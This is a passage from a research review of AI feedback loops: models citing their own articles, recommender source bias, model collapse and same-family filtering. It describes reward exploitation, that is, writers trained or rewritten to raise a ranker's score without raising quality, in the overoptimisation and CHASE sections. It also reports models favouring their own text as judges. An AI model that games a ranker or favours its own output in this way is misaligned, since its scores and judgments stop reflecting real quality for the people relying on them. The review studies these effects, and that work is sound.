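Across all 1,528 simulations, the share rose from 8% to 79.6%. No collapse occurred in a control without the model's own articles. The answers converged in their wording as well as in the ten games they named. In one of the larger experiments, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases of each other rose from 22% to 89%.

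Replacing a single article was often enough to make a comparison question collapse. After one round of Replace One, which changed only one reference, 23% of these questions had collapsed. The share was only slightly higher, at 29%, after one round of Replace All, which changed every reference.

Chance played a large part in what survived. Nine runs of the question about Twitch streamers ended with different sets of names. In a run on the best video games of all time, all ten answers in the first round named *Half-Life*, but none did in the last round. Answers were somewhat less likely to collapse when the first ones were longer and named more things.

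### Whether the model prefers its own articles

A model acts as a selector when it decides which references to use. In this experiment, the selector had the same weights as the writer. To see whether the model favoured its own text, Druck and Smith looked at the second round of Replace One, where one of GPT-5.2 Chat's articles competed with the remaining originals. They sorted the originals with GPTZero, a program that detects AI-written text.

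Human-written originals had a citation rate of 7.4%, AI-written originals 9.4%, and the model's own articles 38.9%. These rates appear to be shares of all citations in the answers, which would mean that a single article by the model, among eight or nine references, received almost two fifths of the citations.

The model's own articles were cited more often even after accounting for differences in quality. GPT-5.2 scored every reference from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including accuracy, relevance and how directly it answered the question. The model's own articles scored higher on most of them, by as much as 1.23 points on directness. But among references with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model's own articles were cited 38.2% of the time, against 13.3% for the originals. In a regression that adjusted for all eight scores, the model's own articles had an advantage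 of 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 23 to 29), while other AI text had no advantage.

Druck and Smith take this as a sign of self-preference, but the scores can't capture an important difference between the references. The model wrote each article from its own answer to the same question, which it had based on the same set of pages. The article therefore gathers the material the model had selected from all the others, and a later answer could cite it for almost every point. No original page, whether written by a person or an AI, had that advantage.

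One of the study's findings fits this explanation. In the Search variant, splitting pages into smaller passages made collapse less likely, which suggests that the articles were influential because they offered a complete answer in one piece. The search tool also retrieved passages from them more often than expected from their share of the pool, so the articles gained an advantage before the model chose anything.

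A fairer comparison would have a second model answer the same question from the same pages, turn that answer into an article and enter both articles together. Druck and Smith suggest testing whether one model over-cites another's articles, but they have not done so. A matched comparison can change the result considerably. When Roytburg and colleagues re-tested judges this way, most of the apparent self-preference disappeared. Until someone runs such a comparison here, the 26 points indicate only how strongly an article built from a model's own answer influences that model. They do not measure how much of the influence comes from authorship, or how a model treats text by others in its family.

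The simulations also leave out new pages on the question from outside the loop, which puts the set-up near the bottom row of the earlier table. Regular new pages from people with first-hand knowledge could slow or stop the collapse.

The real loop could be wider than the simulated one because people can also spread a model's answers through their own writing. For example, someone might ask ChatGPT for the best films and then write an article about the ones it lists. Filtering out AI-written pages would not catch that article.

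### Other models and other rankers

Models from unrelated families can converge in much the same way. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave three small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral a shared pool of 20 posts about cryptocurrencies. At each of 60 steps, every model read a random half of the pool, wrote one sentence on the future of Bitcoin and added it to the pool. The distance between the models, measured using embeddings of their answers, fell from about 20 to about 5.

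By the end, the models had written 90% of the pool, and no new human posts had arrived. Each model read posts at random, with no ranker favouring any of them, so the shared reading alone was enough to make the answers converge. The test covered only one question and three small models, but it shows that a search loop can reduce variety. This can happen even when one model family doesn't both write and rank the content, and using unrelated models would not have prevented it here.

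In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) came closer to a same-family arrangement by having one small model, GPT-5-nano, write pages, rank them and answer questions from them. They took 1,000 questions with ten real web pages each and added 20 AI-written pages per question, one at a time. Each AI-written page combined material from several of the real ones. For comparison, they also ranked the pages with BM25, a standard formula that uses no language model and scores pages by how well their words match the query.

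| AI share of the pool | AI share of the top ten, BM25 | AI share of the top ten, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% |

Both rankers gave AI pages more places than their numbers alone would explain, even though BM25 cannot have a family preference. The AI pages had other advantages. The researchers had told the writer to include distinctive keywords from the real pages, which suits a word-matching formula like BM25. The AI pages also contained the correct answer more often, 67% of the time against 52% for the real pages. In the middle row, GPT-5-nano gave AI pages more places than BM25 did, which could reflect an additional family preference, but that difference had disappeared by the last row.

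Yu and colleagues then repeated the test with AI pages that they had inserted false facts into. These pages never took more than 0.1% of the top-ten places when GPT-5-nano was the ranker, but took between 14% and 24% with BM25. A ranker therefore does not promote everything that its own model wrote. Both tests cover only the selection half of a loop, because the AI pages never drew on what the ranker had selected.

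An earlier simulation did include the full feedback loop. In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) had five language models answer 200 questions from each of four collections, added the answers to the search index, and repeated the process for ten rounds. Human-written text fell below 10% of the top 50 results, partly because the models had by then added about 50 texts per question, enough to fill the list.

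Overall answer accuracy held steady in both studies, but results differed sharply between questions. By the tenth round of *Spiral of Silence*, nearly all of the top five results contained the right answer for questions the models answered correctly, while almost none did for questions they answered wrongly. Hardly any answers still changed between right and wrong. An operator who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed that the pages that could have corrected the mistakes were no longer near the top.

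### The click loop

Recommenders form feedback loops even when people write all the content. Users can respond only to items they see, so only recommended items receive feedback. When that feedback is used for training, the recommender learns mostly about what it has already shown. If engineers also test the recommender on that feedback, the results will tend to confirm the same bias, as the review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) reports that such loops increase the lead of popular items and make users' profiles more alike, and that these effects are generally stronger for users from minority groups.

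*Source Echo Chamber* (2024) adds AI-written text to this loop. The researchers had language models rewrite Amazon descriptions of health, beauty and sports products. They tested four recommenders, each of which processed the descriptions with either BERT or RoBERTa, two older and smaller language models. The recommenders had to predict which product a user would review next, choosing from a mixture of original and rewritten descriptions.

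Source bias existed before any feedback loop began. Judged by the top five results, 21 of the 24 combinations of recommender, text model and product category ranked ChatGPT's versions above the human ones, while the other three slightly favoured the human versions. A few of the researchers' colleagues compared the descriptions and showed no clear preference, so better writing probably does not explain the result, though the check was small.

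The researchers then simulated users who click on an item only if they look at it and it is relevant to them. If an AI-written description sits one place above an equally appealing human one, and users look at the higher place twice as often, the AI version gets twice as many clicks. A recommender trained on those clicks scores the AI version as more appealing and ranks similar text higher next time.

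How much the bias grows depends on how quickly users' attention falls off down the list. In the usual form of this click model, the chance that a user looks at the result in place *k* is (1/*k*)^η, so a larger η means users pay less attention to lower results. The table shows the ranking score for AI text divided by the score for human text after ten rounds of retraining, calculated from the study's results.

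| Recommender | η = 1 | η = 10 | Users look only at the top item |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT4Rec | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| SASRec | 1.3 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| GRU4Rec | 1.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| LRURec | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.6 |

At η = 1, the second place gets half as many looks as the first, and the ratios after ten rounds are no higher than many measured before the loop, which reached about 1.5. At η = 10, the second place gets about a thousandth as many looks. The ratios therefore grow sharply when users hardly look past the first item. A service that automatically plays one recommended video may come close to that, but a list that people scroll through does not.

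*Source Echo Chamber* concludes more broadly that the loop amplifies source bias. That fairly describes its results under steep attention, and in some cases a bias towards AI text emerged where there was none at first. But at η = 1, the simulation gives little reason to expect a runaway effect. It also tests only source bias, because the recommenders' text models were not from the same families as the writers.

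### Language models inside the recommender

Besides reading descriptions, language models in some newer recommenders write a profile of each user, and in others they choose the items. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested both kinds of recommender, as well as a system in which a model invents extra user activity to fill gaps in the training data. The tests used records of film ratings, book purchases and reviews of local businesses.

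The simulation starts from real records up to a cut-off date and divides the time after it into five periods. In each period, the system recommends to each user as many items as that user actually consumed, and the researchers add those recommendations to the user's history as if the user had chosen them. They then retrain the system on the updated histories. In a milder version, half of the new entries are recommendations and half are the user's real choices.

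In the profiles, GPT-4o guessed users' occupations from the films they had rated, and it was wrong for 93% of users. It often described them as film critics, an occupation that did not appear in the data. The error rate was still above 93% in later periods, so the loop did not correct the mistakes or make them noticeably more common.

In the system where a language model chose the films, users split into two groups that drifted apart. The distance between the centres of the groups' user embeddings rose from 3.73 to 9.29. The two groups watched similar genres and were recommended similarly popular films. Park and colleagues formed the groups from the final period's data and traced them backwards, which makes a growing gap easier to find. A conventional recommender showed little or no drift under the same procedure, so the method probably does not fully explain the widening gap.

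Park and colleagues suggest that the model had come to rely on its own earlier recommendations, but their attention figures are only weak evidence of this. When the model chose new films, the past item that received the most attention inside the network was one of its own recommendations for 86% to 92% of users. That share fell to between 45% and 65% when half of the new entries were real choices. A model that paid most attention to recent items, whatever their source, would produce much the same figures, since about half of the recent items in the second case were its own recommendations.

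The clearest result is that real choices improved recall, the share of relevant items that the system recommends. Over the five periods, recall fell by up to 6.19% when the history grew only from recommendations, but rose by 23.74% when half of the new history came from real choices. Park and colleagues describe the full loop as a stress test rather than a realistic deployment, because real users ignore many recommendations and find other items for themselves.

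### What has been observed outside simulations

AI-written pages already make up a large part of what at least one assistant cites. Druck and Smith ran the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions through GPTZero, which classified 38.9% of those cited in January 2026 as AI-written and 42.7% of those cited in June. The share rose from 41.1% to 45.8% for comparison questions and from 20.6% to 27.5% for advice questions.

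These figures include pages that the detector labelled "mixed", which people may have partly written. The confidence intervals, about one point either way, cover sampling error but not detector errors. The sample leans heavily towards "best of" questions, the kind that marketers target, so the share could be quite different across all ChatGPT use.

A high share of AI text does not show that ChatGPT prefers it. Graphite had earlier estimated that AI writes as many online articles as people do, so a share of about two fifths could arise without favouritism. The detector also doesn't identify which model wrote a page. Some of the AI-written pages may have come from ChatGPT's own answers, but nobody has published a count.

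*Correcting the User Feedback-Loop Bias for Recommendation Systems* (2021) reports finding bias from the ordinary click loop in real recommendation systems, and notes that earlier work had shown it mainly in simulations. Correcting for the bias made predictions more accurate and recommendations more varied. But the study is about how people respond to recommended items in general, not how a recommender treats AI-written text.

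There is also evidence that people who consult the same model produce more similar work. Axios describes a study by the Wharton researchers Gideon Nave, Christian Terwiesch and Lennart Meincke in which individuals who used ChatGPT came up with stronger ideas, but groups of users tended to converge on similar ones. If those people publish their ideas, they become the human part of the search feedback loop.

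No published study has traced a real answer into an article and then into later answers. OpenAI told Axios that it is "constantly refining" its search indexing, ranking and model behaviour, but that does not establish how often ChatGPT cites text derived from its own answers. A company that records its assistant's answers and the pages it retrieves could look for matches between them. It could then withhold the matching pages from a random sample of searches and see whether the answers become more varied.

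## Model collapse: training the writer on text that was ranked

In the loops described so far, the writing model's weights stayed the same. If a search company removed the recycled pages from its index, the assistant's answers could become varied again, because the model could still write varied answers. But when a developer trains the next writing model on the last one's output, the new model can't learn whatever that output lacks, and cleaning the index doesn't fix this.

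Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when developers train successive generations of models on model output. Model collapse and a feed becoming more uniform can each happen without the other. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an early stage, in which the model loses rare cases, from a late stage, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

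### How repeated sampling loses variety

Sampling alone can cause collapse. Suppose one in a thousand of the current model's texts contains a certain expression, and the next model learns from 1,000 of those texts. The chance that none of them contains the expression is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data will never use the expression, and neither will its successors.

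The same loss appears when someone repeatedly fits a normal distribution. Draw M numbers from it, calculate their mean and variance, draw M new numbers from the fitted distribution, and repeat. The numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one. If the variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean, each fit therefore comes out a little too narrow:

expected variance after *n* generations = (1 − 1/M)ⁿ × original variance

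With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the original variance is left on average after 100 generations. The expected squared distance between the fitted mean and the true mean has grown to the other 63%. The median run keeps only about 13% of the variance, because a few runs keep a lot and pull the average up.

Dividing by M − 1 instead of M corrects the shrinkage on average, but it doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still falls to zero with probability 1, and that the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this distance grows because the mean wanders, not because rare cases are lost, although readers easily confuse the two.

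Sample size matters a great deal. With a million samples per generation, the expected variance falls by only 0.01% over 100 generations. Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar calculation for a model that copies the frequencies of separate items. The expected number of generations until only one item remains is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original data, a measure of its variety. At the scale of the internet, that would be trillions of generations. Rare items disappear much sooner, but sampling error by itself is a weak reason to expect large models to fail.

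### Replacing data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, had it continue every passage in the training set, and trained the next generation on those continuations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real test text. When later generations were trained on none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance declined only slightly.

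The models wrote their continuations by beam search, which looks for highly probable text instead of sampling at random. The generated training sets were therefore probably less varied than what the models could have written.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that earlier text remains on the internet after a model is trained. They trained small language models, of 9 to 125 million parameters, from scratch on simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. Error on test stories rose with every generation when the new collection replaced the old one, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added it to all the earlier data. The larger training set only partly explains this, because error still rose, though more slowly, when they replaced the data with a set of purely generated stories as large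 as the accumulated one.

Their mathematical analysis uses linear regression. When each generation's data replace the previous data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. When the new data are added to the old, generation *i* adds an amount proportional to 1/*i*², because the new data make up a shrinking part of the pool. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded.

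Even when error stays bounded, it can be larger than it would be with real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which models trained on accumulated synthetic data ended up worse than models trained only on real data. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' test on pictures of faces, error rose slowly even with accumulation, and the generated faces stopped including details such as glasses. The language experiment began with artificial text, because its "real" children's stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

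Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The paper reporting the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

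### Which case real training resembles

Accumulation is the more realistic assumption. Old text stays online, new human text keeps arriving, and developers have been training on larger and better-filtered collections. For these reasons, Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect a catastrophic decline, but they do expect models to lose some of the rare cases in real data. Schaeffer also helped lead the accumulation study, so this is one side's reading of the literature, though its point that old text isn't deleted is hard to dispute.

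Most of the earlier theory that allowed for fresh human text also assumed that developers could tell it from generated text. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, drop that assumption. In their model, each new batch mixes real data with output from the latest model. The developer adds the batch to the pool and fits a normal distribution to everything, without knowing which data are which. They proved that the estimates converge on the truth exactly when

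Σ (real share of batch *t*) × (batch *t*'s share of the pool) = ∞

Any fixed share of real data, however small, satisfies this condition, and so does a share that shrinks towards zero slowly enough. A pool that starts with real data and then receives only generated data does not, because every term is zero. In that case the error stays bounded but never goes away, which fits both sides' results.

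Convergence can be very slow when the model generates most of each batch. If it generates less than half, the estimated mean improves at the best possible rate, and halving its squared error takes about twice as much data. With batches of equal size, the same reduction takes about four times as much data when three quarters of each batch is generated, and about 32 times as much when nine tenths is.

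The web is probably near the point where this slowdown begins. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites and 27.5% on the least connected ones. The theory concerns new pages, where the share must be higher than among all pages. Graphite estimated the share among newly published articles at about half.

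Both figures need careful interpretation, because many different models wrote those pages and developers don't train on the raw web. The theory also assumes that generated data are a fair sample of what the model produces, which is false when a ranker selects among the model's outputs.

### What a ranker changes

Ranked text can enter a training set in two ways. Developers often have a model write many candidates, score them with another model, and train on the best. People also choose which outputs to publish. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of JourneyDB, a dataset of images that users of the image generator Midjourney had picked from sets of four.

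Ranking by a public feed or search engine has a less certain effect on training data. A crawler can collect a page that nobody reads, so ranking affects training only if developers favour popular or well-linked pages, or if people copy what they see.

Suppose a writer uses each of two equally good styles half the time. A ranker slightly prefers one of them, so selection multiplies that style's odds by 1.2, and the next writer learns only from the selected texts. The favoured style's share grows as it did in the earlier model of imitated texts, from 50% to 54.5% after one round, 86% after ten and 99% after 26. Here a round is a full generation of training, so ten rounds could take years.

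A bigger sample doesn't reduce the effect of selection. If the next writer learned from 10,000 randomly chosen texts, chance would typically move the share by half a percentage point, and with a million texts by a twentieth of a point. Selection moves it by 4.5 points in the first round regardless of sample size. The best argument against worrying about collapse, that real training sets are enormous, therefore applies only to sampling error.

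Keeping the old text helps, but less than the earlier dispute might suggest. If each selected set joins a pool that still holds all the earlier ones, the favoured style makes up 59% of the pool after ten rounds instead of 86%. Reaching 86% would take tens of thousands of rounds. But the share never stops rising, because the old text dilutes the preference but doesn't counteract it.

Adding new text that the ranker did not select limits the favoured style's share. If a fifth of each new training set bypasses the ranker and is split evenly between the styles, that share settles near 66%. This works only if the unselected text is independent of the ranker. Text that people wrote after reading a feed full of the favoured style would not be split evenly.

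Ferbach and colleagues proved the general result. In their model, a selector picks one of K candidates, with probabilities that depend on a score called the reward, *r*. When K is large, each round multiplies the probability of a text *x* by a factor proportional to its exponentiated reward:

new probability of *x* = old probability of *x* × *e*^r(*x*) / average of *e*^r

Odds of 1.2 correspond to a difference in reward of only 0.18. If each model trains only on selected output, the average reward rises towards the highest level the first model could already reach, and everything with a lower reward disappears. The average can't rise past that level because selection only reweights what the first model could produce.

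They also tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round a model generated 50,000 images, and selection kept 2,500. As expected, when the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, the output became almost all aeroplanes within ten rounds. A more revealing test rewarded the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. The mix of classes still became steadily more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

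A ranker that favours familiar text could have the same kind of effect. If some styles, dialects or subjects were more predictable to the ranker than others, it would favour them without anyone programming that preference. When Ferbach and colleagues made two thirds of each training set real pictures, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

Later work varies the selector's preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets people's tastes shift towards what they have seen. When training used only selected output, whichever item had an early lead came to dominate. With enough outside reference data, there was a single stable outcome regardless of which item led at first. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) examines selection that switches at random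 between two rewards. In the two-style example, two rankers with opposite preferences that each select half the texts would hold the share at 50%, but two rankers that prefer the same style would not, even if they came from different companies.

### When filtering improves the writer

The same arithmetic can be useful. If the two "styles" are right and wrong answers, and the ranker favours the right ones by odds of 1.2, the share of right answers rises from 50% to 86% in ten rounds. This is why filtering is common in model training, though whether it does harm depends on what the filter responds to.

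*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a model generates data, a verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the model retrains on the accepted items. In the paper's linear regression version, filtering removes noise, so even an imperfect verifier can improve the model at first. Over many rounds, however, the model's estimate moves to the centre of the verifier's beliefs. A stricter verifier makes this happen faster but doesn't change where the estimate ends up.

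Early improvement can therefore be misleading. Suppose the correct value is 0, the model starts at 1, the verifier's judgments centre on −0.4, and each round moves the model a fifth of the remaining distance towards −0.4. After five rounds the model is at 0.06, but further rounds carry it past 0 and its error grows towards 0.4. A developer who stopped testing after round five would think the filter was excellent.

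Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's error score fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. Weaker verifiers produced smaller gains or a decline, and without a verifier, quality fell sharply. The strong verifier was trained on 120 times as many real images as the first generator, so filtering with it passed outside information to the generator.

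The researchers had even better information in their language test, where they could compare a small model's news summaries with summaries written by people. They kept the 12.5% that shared the most words with the human-written versions. Performance improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while unfiltered retraining brought no real gain. A ranker on a public platform has no such reference text to compare with.

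A verifier can speed up model collapse if it sees only a small and unrepresentative part of the real data, because it keeps what resembles that part and discards rare cases that belong in the full data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves this, and reports that combining reference data from several verifiers reduced the loss of variety. Adding real data to the training set may not make up for a bad filter. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that adding a limited amount was not enough in image experiments with deliberately hostile selection.

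### A filter from the writer's own family

Filtering helps when the filter has information that the writer lacks, and a ranker from the writer's own family is likely to have less of it. In Yi and colleagues' model, the extreme case is a verifier whose judgments centre on the writer's current position. Training on the filtered text then leaves the writer where it is, so its mistakes remain however many rounds the developer runs. The loop would look stable because the writer doesn't get worse.

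Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, provide the closest evidence on how family affects filtering. They had 37 open models solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge whether solutions were correct. The judges checked their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of other families. The researchers measured usefulness as

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

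Suppose a writer is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers. If the verifier also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones, perhaps because it comes from the same model family as the writer, the gain falls to 9 points.

Lu and colleagues found that pattern. Among the stronger reasoning models, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, gains from checking were largest when the two models came from different families, smaller when they came from the same family, and minimal when a model checked itself. A model accepted another's wrong answers more often when their solutions were more alike, even if the two came from different families.

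Favouritism is only one possible explanation. Qwen3 models had already checked their own work while solving in 96% of their answers, and DeepSeek models in 73%, so another check by the same model had little left to find. Lu and colleagues also counted a base model and its chat version as separate families. They are one family by the definition used here, so some of the "cross-family" results come from models in the same family.

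A filter from the same model family can still help. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports that models are typically better at picking a good answer than at producing one, and treats this gap as a main source of self-improvement. The gap depends on the task. In Lu and colleagues' tests, filtering helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, where checking an answer can be easier than finding it, and least with questions that require recalling facts. Posts and news articles are more like the factual questions, because a ranker often can't check a claim without already having the answer.

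These experiments filtered answers once and did not retrain the writer. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrained models on their own output to see whether a trait such as superstitious optimism would grow stronger. Without selection, the trait mostly stayed the same or faded. In experiments with free-form documents, it grew markedly in only 12 of 270 runs, and small changes in the amount of data could turn growth into decline.

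The result changed when training favoured the model's own text through direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to make the chosen one more likely and the rejected one less likely. The chosen answers always came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. Traits such as optimism grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme, when each round continued from the previous model's weights, but the growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original weights.

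That is close to a ranker that always prefers its own family's newest text, but the experiment didn't test such a ranker. A fixed rule chose the winners, and no judge read the answers. Real family preferences are also far weaker than a rule that picks the same side every time. The experiment does suggest that a one-sided preference is more dangerous than merely training on model output, and that the danger depends on whether developers keep updating the same weights.

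A same-family filter's errors are also hard to detect if the developer uses the same ranker to test the retrained writer. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) describes a similar problem with Perspective, a widely used tool for scoring how toxic a text is. Developers removed the texts it flagged from training data, and researchers then used it to grade the resulting models. Any harmless text that Perspective wrongly flagged was missing from training, and the grades could not reveal the loss because they relied on the same mistaken standard. Perspective was not from the same family as those models, so using one tool as both filter and grader is enough to hide errors even without a shared family.

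No published experiment has retrained a writer for several generations on text selected by a ranker from its own family and compared the results with those from an unrelated ranker. A good test would start several copies of one writer from the same weights and give each the same amount of human text. One copy would learn from randomly chosen output, another from output selected by a related ranker, and a third from output selected by an unrelated ranker that is equally good at recognising quality. Researchers would have to measure the results with human judges or answer keys rather than with either ranker. They could mistake ordinary collapse for an effect of ranking if there were no random group, and a weak ranker for a biased one if the two rankers differed in ability.

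## Reward exploitation: when the writer learns to please the ranker

A writer trained on text that a ranker selected learns to produce whatever the ranker scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. Reward exploitation is raising the ranker's score without raising the quality the score was meant to measure. If a ranker gives extra credit for subheadings because good articles often have them, a writer can exploit this by adding subheadings to bad articles instead of writing better ones.

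Self-preference is a tendency of the ranker that exists even if nobody tries to raise a score. Exploitation needs optimisation pressure, a process that keeps whatever scores higher. Training the writer on the ranker's scores is one such process. A person who asks for twenty drafts and posts the highest-scoring one applies the same kind of pressure without changing any model's weights, and so does a marketer who copies the features of top-ranked pages. None of these cases requires the writer and ranker to be related.

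### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as this pressure increases. It studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Asking people to check every result would have cost too much, so the researchers used one large reward model's scores in place of human judgment and called them the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with that model and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels.

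The researchers then optimised a writer against the smaller models in two ways. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the writer's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-*n* sampling, the writer stays the same, but it produces *n* answers and the reward model picks one. Either way, the score from the smaller model kept climbing, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

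best-of-*n*: gold reward = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised writer and the original. The divergence measures how far the probabilities of the writer's answers have moved. The gold reward starts at zero. The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces them. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at *d* = 2, which takes about 148 drafts, and returns to its starting level at *d* = 4, which takes about 24 million. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using up to 1,000 drafts, and it still held with up to 60,000.

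Random error in the scores can't easily explain the fall. If the score is quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, then the expected quality of a text rises with its score by

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

for each extra point. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in score is real. The ranker promises more than it delivers, but quality never goes down. For quality to fall, the noise must have more extreme values than a bell curve, or the reward model must be wrong about certain kinds of text in a systematic way, so that optimisation steers the writer towards them.

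Larger reward models and more training data led to higher gold rewards. A larger writer gained less from the optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the two scores was about the same. All the models were built on GPT-3, so the experiment can't show whether a shared family makes a difference.

Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), writers trained against small Qwen3 judges eventually got very high scores from those judges, while their scores from a much larger OpenAI model dropped. Judges that reasoned before scoring made the decline milder but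 didn't prevent it.

### Twenty rounds of rewriting for a ranker

Those experiments optimised one writer, but on the web many people rewrite their pages at once and imitate the pages that do well. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *CHASE*, using a different model family for each role. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents, GPT-5.4-mini rewrote them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged their quality.

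The simulation covered six subject areas, with 20 queries per area and five to ten documents per query. In every round, the ranker ranked each query's documents five times, with the input order shuffled, and the researchers averaged the results. They labelled the top 10% of documents as winners and used a simple statistical model to find which five of 25 measurable features best separated winners from the rest. The features included length, number of paragraphs, density of citations and similarity to the query. The rewriter changed a random selection of the other documents, about 29% per round, to bring those five features closer to the winners' average. It was instructed to keep all factual claims and invent nothing.

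The rewritten documents therefore came to resemble the winners by design. To test whether closer resemblance still went along with higher quality, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between documents' closeness to the winners' profile and their quality scores, which Claude assigned on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Subject area | Correlation, start → round 20 | Average quality, start → round 20 |
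|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 3.51 → 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 → 0.062 | 2.27 → 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 → 0.004 | 3.02 → 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 → 0.095 | 2.91 → 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 2.20 → 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 3.03 → 3.03 |

The correlation fell in all six areas, by 0.068 on average. Quality changed little, rising in retail, slipping in books and barely moving in the others. The rewriting made the features that the ranker seemed to reward a poorer guide to which documents were good, mostly without making the documents worse.

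The correlations were weak from the start. Their average over the six areas fell from 0.122 to 0.068 after five rounds and 0.054 after twenty. About four fifths of the drop came in the first five rounds, by which time roughly four fifths of the documents that never won would have been rewritten at least once. This looks more like a single shift than an accelerating decline. In news, the correlation was higher at round 15 than at the start, so the fall there depends on when the simulation stopped.

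A control experiment in three areas kept the rewriting but picked the target features at random. The correlation changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 when the targets came from the ranking. This suggests that rewriting alone doesn't account for the decline. But in debate, the correlation before any rewriting was 0.104 in the main experiment and 0.009 in the control, and that gap is larger than the effect being measured.

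Documents that the ranker placed higher were much more likely to be cited when the same model wrote an answer from them, so rank was a fair proxy for visibility. Another Claude model audited 3,472 of the rewrites and found invented content in only 3.4%. Although the H in CHASE stands for "homogenization", the documents for each query hardly became more alike.

This kind of failure occurred even though the three roles were held by three unrelated families, so giving the writing and the ranking to different companies does not remove it. The simulation had no same-family version, so it is unknown whether using the same family would have made the decline worse.

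### Clicks and simulated audiences as rewards

No model's weights changed in that simulation, but developers can also train a writer directly on rankings. Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLRF*, using the results of simulated ranking contests. Their writers consistently outperformed earlier methods of rewriting documents to rank higher.

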